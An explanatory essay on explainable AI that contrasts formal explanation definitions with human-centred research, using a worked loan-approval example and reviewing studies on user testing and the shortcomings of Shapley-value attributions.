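# Joining formal interpretability research with human-centred explanation research

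## What do formal and human-centred researchers each mean by an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult because engineers do not write the systems' rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit the data. The resulting system may work well even though no one, often including its developers, can say why it gives one answer and not another. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic admitted that it does not know how its own language models do most of what they do.

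Two groups of researchers work on this problem, mostly separately. *Formal research* defines explanations mathematically and proves or computes their properties. *Human-centred research* designs explanations around people's needs and tests them on people. The two groups mean different things by "explanation", as a small example shows.

### One loan, two ways of asking why

Suppose a bank uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into classes, to decide on loans. The inputs are three facts about each applicant, which the field calls *features*: whether income is sufficient, whether the repayment history is good, and whether there is a guarantor. The output is the *prediction*, a word researchers use even where nothing lies in the future. Here it is either "approve" or "refuse", and the rule is this:

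*The classifier approves a loan if income is sufficient and there is either a good repayment history or a guarantor.*

Having both also counts. Amina, an invented applicant, has a sufficient income, a good repayment history and her brother as guarantor, and the classifier approves her loan. Why? (A real credit model would have picked up its rule from past loans and would use far more features, so nobody could simply read the answer off.)

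A formal researcher takes the question to mean: which of these facts guarantee the approval? Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, treat the model as a function π that maps every possible input to a prediction. Amina's case is one input, v, with the prediction π(v). A set X of features answers the question if the following condition holds:

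*For every possible input x: if x has the same values as v on all the features in X, then π(x) = π(v).*

"Every" covers each combination of values that could occur, even if the bank has never met such an applicant. If X meets this condition and dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee, X is an *abductive explanation*. Income together with repayment history is one for Amina. Income together with the guarantor is another, and neither is more correct. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that a single case may have several. With three yes-or-no features, one can check these conditions by hand. For larger models, researchers translate the model into logical formulas and use an automated reasoner to check them, a method that *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) sets out for models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

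Abductive explanations select features, whereas a *feature attribution* gives each feature a score for its share in the output. For images, the features are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a *saliency map*, which highlights the high-scoring regions. The best-known attribution tool, SHAP, borrows from game theory. It treats the features as players in a team and averages how much the expected prediction shifts when each one joins. This definition is exact, but it can measure something other than what its users suppose, and the scores need not agree with the logical definition. Létoffé and colleagues give a decision tree with three features in which one feature alone settles the prediction for a particular input. That feature gets a SHAP score of exactly 0, while the other two, which contribute nothing to guaranteeing the prediction, score about 0.08 and −0.5.

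A human-centred researcher would first want to know who is reading. Amina may be wondering whether her brother can withdraw as guarantor. If so, she needs the explanation "income and repayment history", because those two facts secure the loan without him. "Income and guarantor" is equally true but could easily leave her thinking that he has to stay. A loan officer with two minutes per file would need a different explanation, as would a regulator looking for discrimination. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) include the reader in their definition of interpreting a system, which is to present it in terms that a human can understand. They expect the right presentation to vary with the reader's expertise and available time.

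A human-centred explanation can have little to do with the model. *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (Koch and Fortes Rey, 2020) gives the example of an online shop that suggests a product. A conventional XAI system might list the data behind the suggestion, such as previous purchases or other websites the shopper has visited. A human-centred one might describe how the product would work with things the shopper already owns. By the formal definition, that description does not explain the prediction.

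Researchers test whether people have understood an explanation by running *user studies*, in which they show people explanations and measure the effects. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts what these studies measure into trust, understanding, usability, and how well person and machine perform together. Understanding here concerns the reader's *mental model*, meaning their picture of how the system behaves. Asking people whether they understand is a poor way to measure it. Rong and colleagues found that explanations increased people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their understanding as measured by tests.

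A common test is *forward simulation*, in which people predict the model's output on new inputs. In the loan example, a reader has been told, correctly, that Amina's income and repayment history guaranteed her approval. The next applicant has a sufficient income and a guarantor but a poor repayment history. Many readers would presumably predict a refusal, but the classifier approves the loan. Their mental model would be wrong even though the explanation was true, minimal and provable, because it is easy to mistake one sufficient condition for the whole rule.

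### How people explain things to one another

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things in everyday life. He did so because, in his view, XAI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

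Miller found that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. Someone whose loan application was refused could also have several foils in mind: why it was refused rather than approved, why it was refused when a neighbour's was approved, or why it was refused this year after one was approved last year.

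Formal researchers also use the term "contrastive explanation", which Létoffé and colleagues define as a minimal set of features such that some change to their values would change the prediction. This definition suits the applicant who expected an approval, but not the one who is thinking of the neighbour, because the neighbour's file plays no part in it.

People are also *selective*. They rarely give, or want, all the causes of an event, and they tend to pick the abnormal ones. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people cite the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the atmosphere. Both were necessary, but oxygen is present at every launch. The loan rule has one necessary cause plus either of two others, a structure Miller takes from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Miller reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that people prefer to cite the necessary cause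 in such cases, which for Amina would be her income. But income alone does not guarantee the approval, so the answer people find most natural may not be an abductive explanation. If nearly everyone who applies to this bank has a sufficient income, people could instead cite her repayment history, because her income would not be unusual.

Miller calls explanation *social* because what is worth mentioning also depends on the listener. Explanation follows the rules of cooperative conversation: people say what they believe, say no more than necessary, and stay relevant. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants changed their explanation to supply what they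 thought the listener lacked. Statistics alone make unsatisfying explanations; for example, a student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most students did.

None of the usual formal criteria refers to a listener. *Faithfulness* means that the explanation agrees with what the model computes. *Completeness* means that it includes all the causes, and *minimality* means that it includes nothing superfluous. Minimality can look like the selection a human speaker makes, since both shorten the explanation, but the speaker leaves out what the listener doesn't need rather than what the guarantee doesn't need.

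Short, selective answers may not always be best for software. Miller also reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a program that recommends songs, in which they varied how correct and how complete its explanations were. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best mental models, though they took more effort. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them, perhaps because they were trying to learn how the program worked, not just asking about one surprising event. Kulesza and colleagues advised making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, and Miller notes that the last aim conflicts with the other two. Most of the evidence in Miller's survey also concerns people explaining human actions and everyday events to other people. It is reasonable to infer that people will want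 the same from a machine, since they readily credit artificial agents with human traits, but most of this evidence does not test that inference.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers with such different aims need a way to compare their results. Many use the scheme of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

An *application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. If an explanation is for doctors, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. A proper comparison includes explanations written by other humans. In the bank's case, loan officers would work through actual files. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for, but it takes experts' time and careful design.

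*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say how an input would have to change to produce a different output. This is cheaper, and it suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can understand under severe time pressure.

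A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of features it mentions. This score is a *proxy metric*. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies mainly where earlier experiments on people have shown that the property matters, or where a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Amina's two abductive explanations show why the earlier experiments are important. Each has two features, so a brevity score cannot separate them, yet one answers her question about her brother and the other is likely to mislead her.

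Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each level to inform the others, with real tasks determining what the simplified tasks preserve and automatic scores tracking performance in real use. To find out which scores do this, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in the cells. They conceded that filling it would be expensive, since every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. In the meantime, they asked researchers to match their evaluations to their claims, so anyone who claims to help doctors should test with doctors or on something close to their task.

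### True but unusable, convincing but false

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives good reason to doubt that a sufficiently faithful explanation will automatically be useful, and so that formal research could do the job alone. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. Visible weights are about as faithful as an explanation can get, since they are the model.

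People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best at forward simulation, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model when it predicted far too high a price for two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Information overload seems to be the reason, because the difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd apartments. Professional appraisers might have coped better, but the result shows that passing one test of understanding does not guarantee better decisions.

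An explanation can mislead people who find it convincing and helpful, so their reactions aren't enough to judge it by. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote if-then rules to explain it. The rules left out race and gender and cited acceptable features, such as earlier time in jail and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's actual rules. A simple automatic check might not have caught the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still mislead, because it can replace race with features that correlate with it.

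An explanation can improve people's decisions without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights words to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can judge *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is, but they could judge faithfulness only if they already knew how the model reasoned, and then they would not need the explanation.

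Not everyone accepts that faithfulness should come first. Users studied in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) never asked to understand how the algorithm worked. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), on software that detects fake reviews, argues that insisting on faithfulness can even do harm if it gives people a false sense of understanding. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a health app that answers a worried 72-year-old with accurate blood-pressure averages and adherence scores. She reads them twice but never raises the matter with her doctor. These are fair objections to faithful explanations that nobody can use, but they make a much weaker case for unfaithful ones, at least where someone's liberty or money depends on what the model really did. *XALIGN* (2026) seems closer to right in treating faithfulness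 as necessary but not enough.

Language models make the choice more pressing because they can produce a fluent account of their own behaviour on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful. Checking their faithfulness is hard because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and must use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

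## Why are formal methods so rarely tested on people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked in 2017 for experiments that would show which automatic scores predict real usefulness. Such experiments need human participants, but most XAI researchers still don't involve any. One team found tests on people in 0.7% of papers, and another found them in 11%.

### Two counts that disagree

The lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues' *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). The team spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a database covering all research fields. A broad search of titles and abstracts for phrases such as "explainable AI" returned 18,254 papers. A narrower search kept the 253 that also used a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback". Three people then read and scored each of these papers. The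 team excluded 16 as off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 included some test of their method on people. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

Suh and colleagues noticed some recurring substitutes for testing in the 109 papers without a test on people. Some authors held that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others only trained their system on data from people or compared its output with labels that people had written.

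The higher figure is from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that XAI researchers should put foundations before new methods. After filtering for relevance, they had 617 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, all from three major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study.

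Much of the gap between 0.7% and 11% probably comes from the searches. Suh and colleagues could find a test only if the title or abstract mentioned it, and a paper about a new method may describe its user study only in the body. Their search also required a word such as "human" or "user" to come just before a word from a short list, which included "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview" but not "study", so an abstract that said only "we ran a user study" would not have matched. Their 18,254 papers came from every field, and presumably include many that apply an existing tool to their own data and have no new explanation method to test.

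Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% is probably a minimum. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers that contained user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues allowed for a large error, and pointed out that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%.

The 11% is uncertain too. To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions about papers by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). Since the questions were of 20 kinds, probably only one or two of the 25 were about user studies. The share was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, but the model could have made the same mistakes at each one. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which covered 300 papers from top AI conferences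 and found that one in five had evaluated with users. Somewhere between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair estimate for the main AI conferences, but nobody has a good figure for XAI as a whole.

Neither count separates formal research from the rest, but the 617 papers give some idea of how common it is. At most 22% of them had a formal definition or a user study, so at least 78% had neither. If the two occurred independently, about seven papers would have both. Most authors at these conferences propose a method without formally defining its goal or testing it on anyone, so the field is not made up mainly of mathematicians who ignore people.

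### The user studies that exist

More user studies would not help much if they resembled the existing ones. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies in the 607 papers they examined had no baseline, such as people working without an explanation. Without a baseline, researchers can't tell whether participants did better because of the explanation or because they had seen the model's prediction. Most studies also lacked placebo explanations (which look like explanations but carry no information about the model), discussed no limitations, and could not be reproduced. Their participants and settings had little in common with those in real use.

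*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also found that many studies had unclear procedures, did not specify their measures, or did not report participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI. These omissions make the results hard to apply elsewhere. Among the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' test, 13 did not give the number of participants. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used college students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Suh and colleagues counted all of these as tests, so the number of papers with good evidence is well below 128.

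Few researchers repeat each other's studies either, as Nava Tintarev told a 2025 seminar. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises the seminar's results.

### How users of these methods choose and check them

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used XAI. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only models simple enough to read directly. The main results cover the other 34. Seven in ten of these worked at universities, so the answers describe researchers better than they describe banks or hospitals.

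Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% said it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common choice, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques.

Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users. Four had run a user study. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were correct because the explanations matched expectations. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which 44% did. That tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a model has learned something foolish, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to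 an expert.

Even so, 44% said the method had helped significantly and another 32% said it had helped moderately. This is some evidence that the method is useful, since these people had actual projects. But Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

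### What stands in the way

To test an explanation on people, a researcher has to decide who those people are and what they should be able to do afterwards. Many XAI papers leave this open. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that even common types of explanation have no agreed definition. For example, some researchers use sparse autoencoders (networks that split another network's internal activity into many features) to find "concepts" in a model without defining precisely what a concept is. Many methods also have settings with no clear meaning. The feature-attribution tool LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. Someone has to choose how similar those inputs should be, but it is not clear what that choice is supposed to control. A user study of LIME with one setting might therefore reveal little about LIME with another.

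Abductive explanations avoid this problem because their definition is exact. But the definition doesn't specify who the explanation is for, so a researcher can't tell from it whether to test Amina's explanation on applicants or on loan officers, or what to ask them.

Researchers often assume, rather than test, that a mathematical property is good for people. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, criticises many XAI papers for naming no task and instead deriving guarantees of faithfulness, which may or may not help anyone use the explanation.

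In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly. They simulated a classifier that sorted curves by whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar bumps elsewhere in the curve hid that stretch, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to find it. The researchers split the 200 participants into four groups, whose highlights overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After practice with feedback, the participants predicted the classifier's output on new curves.

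| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. People did much better with perfect highlights than with the two worst kinds, so correctness clearly mattered. But going from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, although it would have been a large improvement on an automatic metric. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, some participants stayed near chance while others did very well. This was one artificial task, and the thresholds may differ in other settings, but the result shows that a better score need not mean better understanding.

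Checking every property in this way would take a long time. Timo Speith told the seminar that he had found nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI in 160 publications, many with overlapping or inconsistent names. The researchers best placed to run the experiments work in human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers, but Stumpf and colleagues say the criteria are often not well defined or easy for these researchers to interpret.

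Cost also discourages testing. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) attributes the shortage of user studies to "prohibitive cost and effort". The paper covers tools that explain Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing which experiment to try next. Only one of the methods it reviews came with any testing on people.

For studies with lay people, this excuse is weaker than it sounds. Baer and colleagues paid their participants £3 each, or £600 in total, and half of them finished within about 12 minutes. Designing the experiment, getting ethical approval and analysing the answers surely took far longer, but a research group that can train neural networks usually has the resources for this. Experts are harder to recruit. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a project to help senior reviewers at a conference match papers to suitable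 reviewers. The senior reviewers usually work under time pressure, and the researchers began with a simplified task and stand-in users.

The time and money a user study takes are harder to justify when the work earns little credit. A machine-learning researcher can compare a new method with older ones on a standard metric and submit the paper. A user study delays submission, and reviewers may not see it as much of a contribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at HCI venues, which their count left out. They ask reviewers to give credit for careful problem statements and evaluation designs, and Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to value good user studies more. Both requests suggest that this work currently gets too little credit.

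Human-centred research is also separated from formal work. Rong and colleagues reviewed user studies from HCI and AI and found that the studies drew on hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences. Moshkovitz and colleagues also coded small samples from two more applied conferences in 2025, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language. User studies were nearly twice as common there (19% at CVPR and 20% at ACL), but formal definitions were rarer (0% and 4%, respectively).

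Telling researchers about the problem may not change much. Eleven of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined cited a 2017 article in which Miller and two co-authors had already criticised XAI researchers for not testing on people. Six of the eleven ran such a test, about the same rate as in the other papers. Eleven papers is a very small sample, but the result fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' view that researchers already know about the gap.

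### Checklists and tested proxies

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions for any XAI paper:

1. Does the paper define precisely what the explanation should achieve, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment refute the main claim?
3. Does the paper test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world use, and not just a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
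5. Do people test the explanation in its intended setting?

An abductive explanation of Amina's loan does well on some of these questions. A single possible applicant with the same income and repayment history whom the classifier refuses would refute it, and a proof that no such applicant exists would show that it is faithful. It also has a concrete use, in lending. But a paper that stopped there would fail the last question, and it would pass the first only if it stated whether the explanation was for Amina or for the bank.

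Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, treats the five criteria on the list as goals, and admits that his own and his co-authors' papers don't necessarily meet them all. He is stricter only about claims that cannot easily be refuted, which he thinks authors should consider removing.

Where a full user study is impossible, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept a proxy metric that researchers have validated on a named task. At Amina's bank, the task could be spotting applications that the classifier wrongly refused. Researchers would give loan officers explanations of different lengths and count the errors that each group catches. If officers with shorter explanations catch more, researchers could use brevity to score new explanation methods for this task without recruiting officers each time. The experiment would not justify using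 the same score for explanations to applicants, who have a different task. Baer and colleagues' result suggests also testing the metric at several levels, because it may track people's performance over only part of its range.

A researcher can do this for one metric and one task at a time, without filling in Doshi-Velez and Kim's whole table. Moshkovitz and colleagues present such metrics as a cheaper complement to tests on people, but concede that the metrics cannot fully replace those tests. Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards for user studies and less reliance on evaluation without people.

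Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that an explanation is mathematically sound before running a user study on it. This is sensible, as there is little point in testing an explanation on people if it misdescribes the model. But researchers might check soundness and never run the user study, which may be what happened in many of the papers that tested faithfulness without one.

### Is it too early for foundations?

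Moshkovitz and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that XAI is too young for foundations. On this view, many current methods are broken or misleading, so it might be better to throw them out and try new ones than to build theory on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations rather than theorems about existing methods, and that researchers would need those goals and evaluations anyway to decide which methods to throw out. They seem right to me about evaluation, though fixing a definition too early could steer researchers towards whatever is easy to formalise.

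Another objection is that quick empirical work helps practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. The survey gives this some support, since about three-quarters of respondents said their method had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting foundations is short-sighted because good ones would spare researchers many dead ends, but they have no example from XAI to support this prediction. Their survey offers a better argument, because if 44% of users can't check the quality of an explanation, those users also can't know how much their method really helped.

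Moshkovitz and colleagues address a harder objection, that XAI may find methods that work long before anyone has a theory of them, as deep learning did. They think this unlikely because deep learning had a clear measure of success, such as how many images a method classified correctly. XAI researchers have no comparable measure, so they could go on producing methods indefinitely without learning which are better.

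Srinivas hopes that XAI will eventually have its own ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became the shared benchmark for computer vision. One benchmark seems unlikely to fill that role. In a paper with Moshkovitz, he advises against a single benchmark for tests on people, because tasks and users differ so much between domains. A collection of benchmarks, each for a specific task and group of users, would fit their argument better.

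Suh and colleagues address a more practical complaint, that human participants are biased and representative samples are hard to assemble. They reply that researchers already measure accuracy on datasets with the same problems. The comparison holds for bias but not for the effort involved. Everyone can reuse a dataset once it is built, whereas each new explanation method needs new participants unless a validated proxy can replace them.

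Some work may not need user studies. Suh and colleagues make an exception for scientists who use explanations to discover how something works, since experts can check the discovery directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that are presented as useful to someone, rather than research on models' internals meant to advance the science of deep learning. About 19% of the 617 papers they examined were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and some of those would qualify for the exception. It no longer applies once researchers claim that their findings will help a doctor, an auditor or a developer.

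## What do formal guarantees promise, and at what cost?

An abductive explanation guarantees that everyone who shares certain facts with Amina gets the same decision. User studies and the popular attribution tools cannot establish this. But the explanation can be hard to compute and is often long, and its guarantee covers less than a reader might assume. The loan rule is small enough to work through by hand.

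### What keeps a decision and what would change it

Call sufficient income feature 1, a good repayment history feature 2 and a guarantor feature 3. Each has the value 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The rule is then:

*x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)*

Amina is the input (1, 1, 1). The classifier approves three of the eight possible applicants: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

Feature 1 alone does not guarantee her approval, because the classifier rejects (1, 0, 0). Features 2 and 3 together do not guarantee it either, because the classifier rejects (0, 1, 1). The sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} each guarantee approval, and removing any feature from either set loses the guarantee, so these are her two abductive explanations.

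A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could flip the prediction. Hers are {1} and {2, 3}. The classifier would refuse her if her income alone were different, or if she lost both her good history and her guarantor.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) states that every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. If a pair had none in common, someone could change all the features in the contrastive explanation while leaving those in the abductive one fixed, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. Anyone who has listed all the explanations of one kind can also work out all those of the other. For example, Amina's abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with each of her contrastive explanations, {1} and {2, 3}.

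Logicians call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. All three features are relevant to Amina's approval. Relevance concerns only what the classifier does, so if it approves someone who will never repay, that approval has an equally rigorous explanation.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* sets out the standard procedure. It starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, searching each time for a counterexample. For Amina it goes like this:

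1. Try dropping income. Could the classifier refuse someone with a good history and a guarantor? Yes, if their income is insufficient, so income stays.
2. Try dropping the history. Could the classifier refuse someone with a sufficient income and a guarantor? No, so the history goes.
3. Try dropping the guarantor. Could the classifier refuse someone with a sufficient income, whatever their history? Yes, if they also have a poor history and no guarantor, so the guarantor stays.

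The result is {1, 3}. If the procedure tries dropping the guarantor before the history, it ends with {1, 2}. One pass is enough, and income needs no second test, because dropping more features from a set that has already failed only lets in more applicants and can't remove the counterexample.

Nobody can answer these questions for a real model by inspection. For boosted trees (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees), each path through a tree becomes an if-then formula, such as "if age is below 25, this tree outputs −2". A further formula adds up the outputs, and the sign of the total gives the class. An automated solver then looks for feature values that satisfy these formulas, match the features still in the explanation, and produce the other class. It either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. A tool that only samples applicants can find a counterexample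 but can't prove that none exists, since it could check 10,000 applicants and miss the one the model refuses.

### Shapley values for the same approval

SHAP estimates *Shapley values*, which game theorists devised in the 1950s. To apply them to a prediction, one has to decide what a set S of features is worth without the others. The usual choice, v(S), is the model's average output over all inputs that match the case on those features. If all eight applicants are equally likely, v(S) is 3/8 when no feature is known, 3/4 when only Amina's income is known, and 1 when her history is known as well.

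The score of a feature is the average amount it adds to v over all the orders in which one could reveal the features:

| Order of revealing | Income adds | History adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, history | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| History, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| History, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, history | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
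| Guarantor, history, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

In general, with n features, the score of feature i is:

*the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Once v is chosen, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy these four axioms. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output, here 1 − 3/8 = 5/8. Two features that always add the same amount get the same score, as the history and the guarantor do. A feature that never adds anything gets 0. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

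These are sensible rules for dividing up 5/8, but they don't ensure that a feature irrelevant to a particular decision gets 0. Suppose Tom has a good history and a guarantor but an insufficient income. The classifier refuses him, and {1} is the only abductive explanation, because his income alone guarantees refusal. His Shapley values are −11/24 for income and +1/24 for each of the other two features. The history and the guarantor are irrelevant to his refusal in the logical sense, but each still gets a nonzero score. For example, learning only that Tom has a good history raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2.

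The score for Tom's history can be defended as showing that his history counted in his favour. But it will mislead anyone who reads the scores as a list of what determined the refusal. Much of the dispute about SHAP stems from the difference between these two readings.

### The case against SHAP scores, and a repair

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that even exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features nonzero scores, rank them above relevant ones, and give relevant features a score of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a particularly clear example with four yes-or-no features. One can picture it as an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if it is not muted and exactly one sensor has been triggered. Currently, the mute is off, no sensor has been triggered, and the alarm is silent.

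The three quiet sensors guarantee silence, whatever the position of the mute switch. No single sensor or pair of sensors would be enough, so the only abductive explanation consists of all three, and the mute switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor has −0.12. The alarm sounds in 3 of its 16 possible states, all with the mute off, so learning that the mute is off doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be revealed, so it includes this increase even though the switch makes no difference once all three sensors are known to be quiet.

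In the decision tree from Létoffé and colleagues described earlier, the deciding feature scored 0 because its contributions cancelled out. A smaller model of theirs shows how this happens. It has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever the first is on. If the first is off, it outputs 3/2 when the second is on and −1/2 when the second is off. When both are on, the first feature alone determines the output. But fixing that feature first raises the average output by 1/4, while fixing it after the second lowers the average by 1/4. Its score is the mean of these two changes, which is 0. The second feature, which has no effect on the output when the first is on, scores 1/4.

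To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant rules on four yes-or-no features. They report the share of rules with a problem on at least one of their 16 inputs. Dividing their counts by the total number of inputs gives a milder picture:

| Problem | Rules affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.7% | 75% |
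| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The ranking ignores plus and minus signs. The first problem is nearly universal, but Tom's case shows that it is also the easiest to defend. The serious misrankings are much rarer. The figures also cover every possible rule, most of which no bank or hospital would ever use, so they are weak evidence of how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

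Defenders of Shapley values reply that the mute switch's score has the opposite sign from the sensors' scores, so a careful reader would see that it pushes towards an alarm. This helps with the alarm but not with the cases in the third row of the table. They also object that the counterexamples were all yes-or-no rules. Huang and Marques-Silva answered this with classifiers with more values and more classes, but some of these examples treat class labels as numbers. If the classes are "cat", "dog" and "horse", their average means nothing, and renumbering them would change the scores. The two-feature model above avoids this problem because its output really is a number. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that rules with such misrankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

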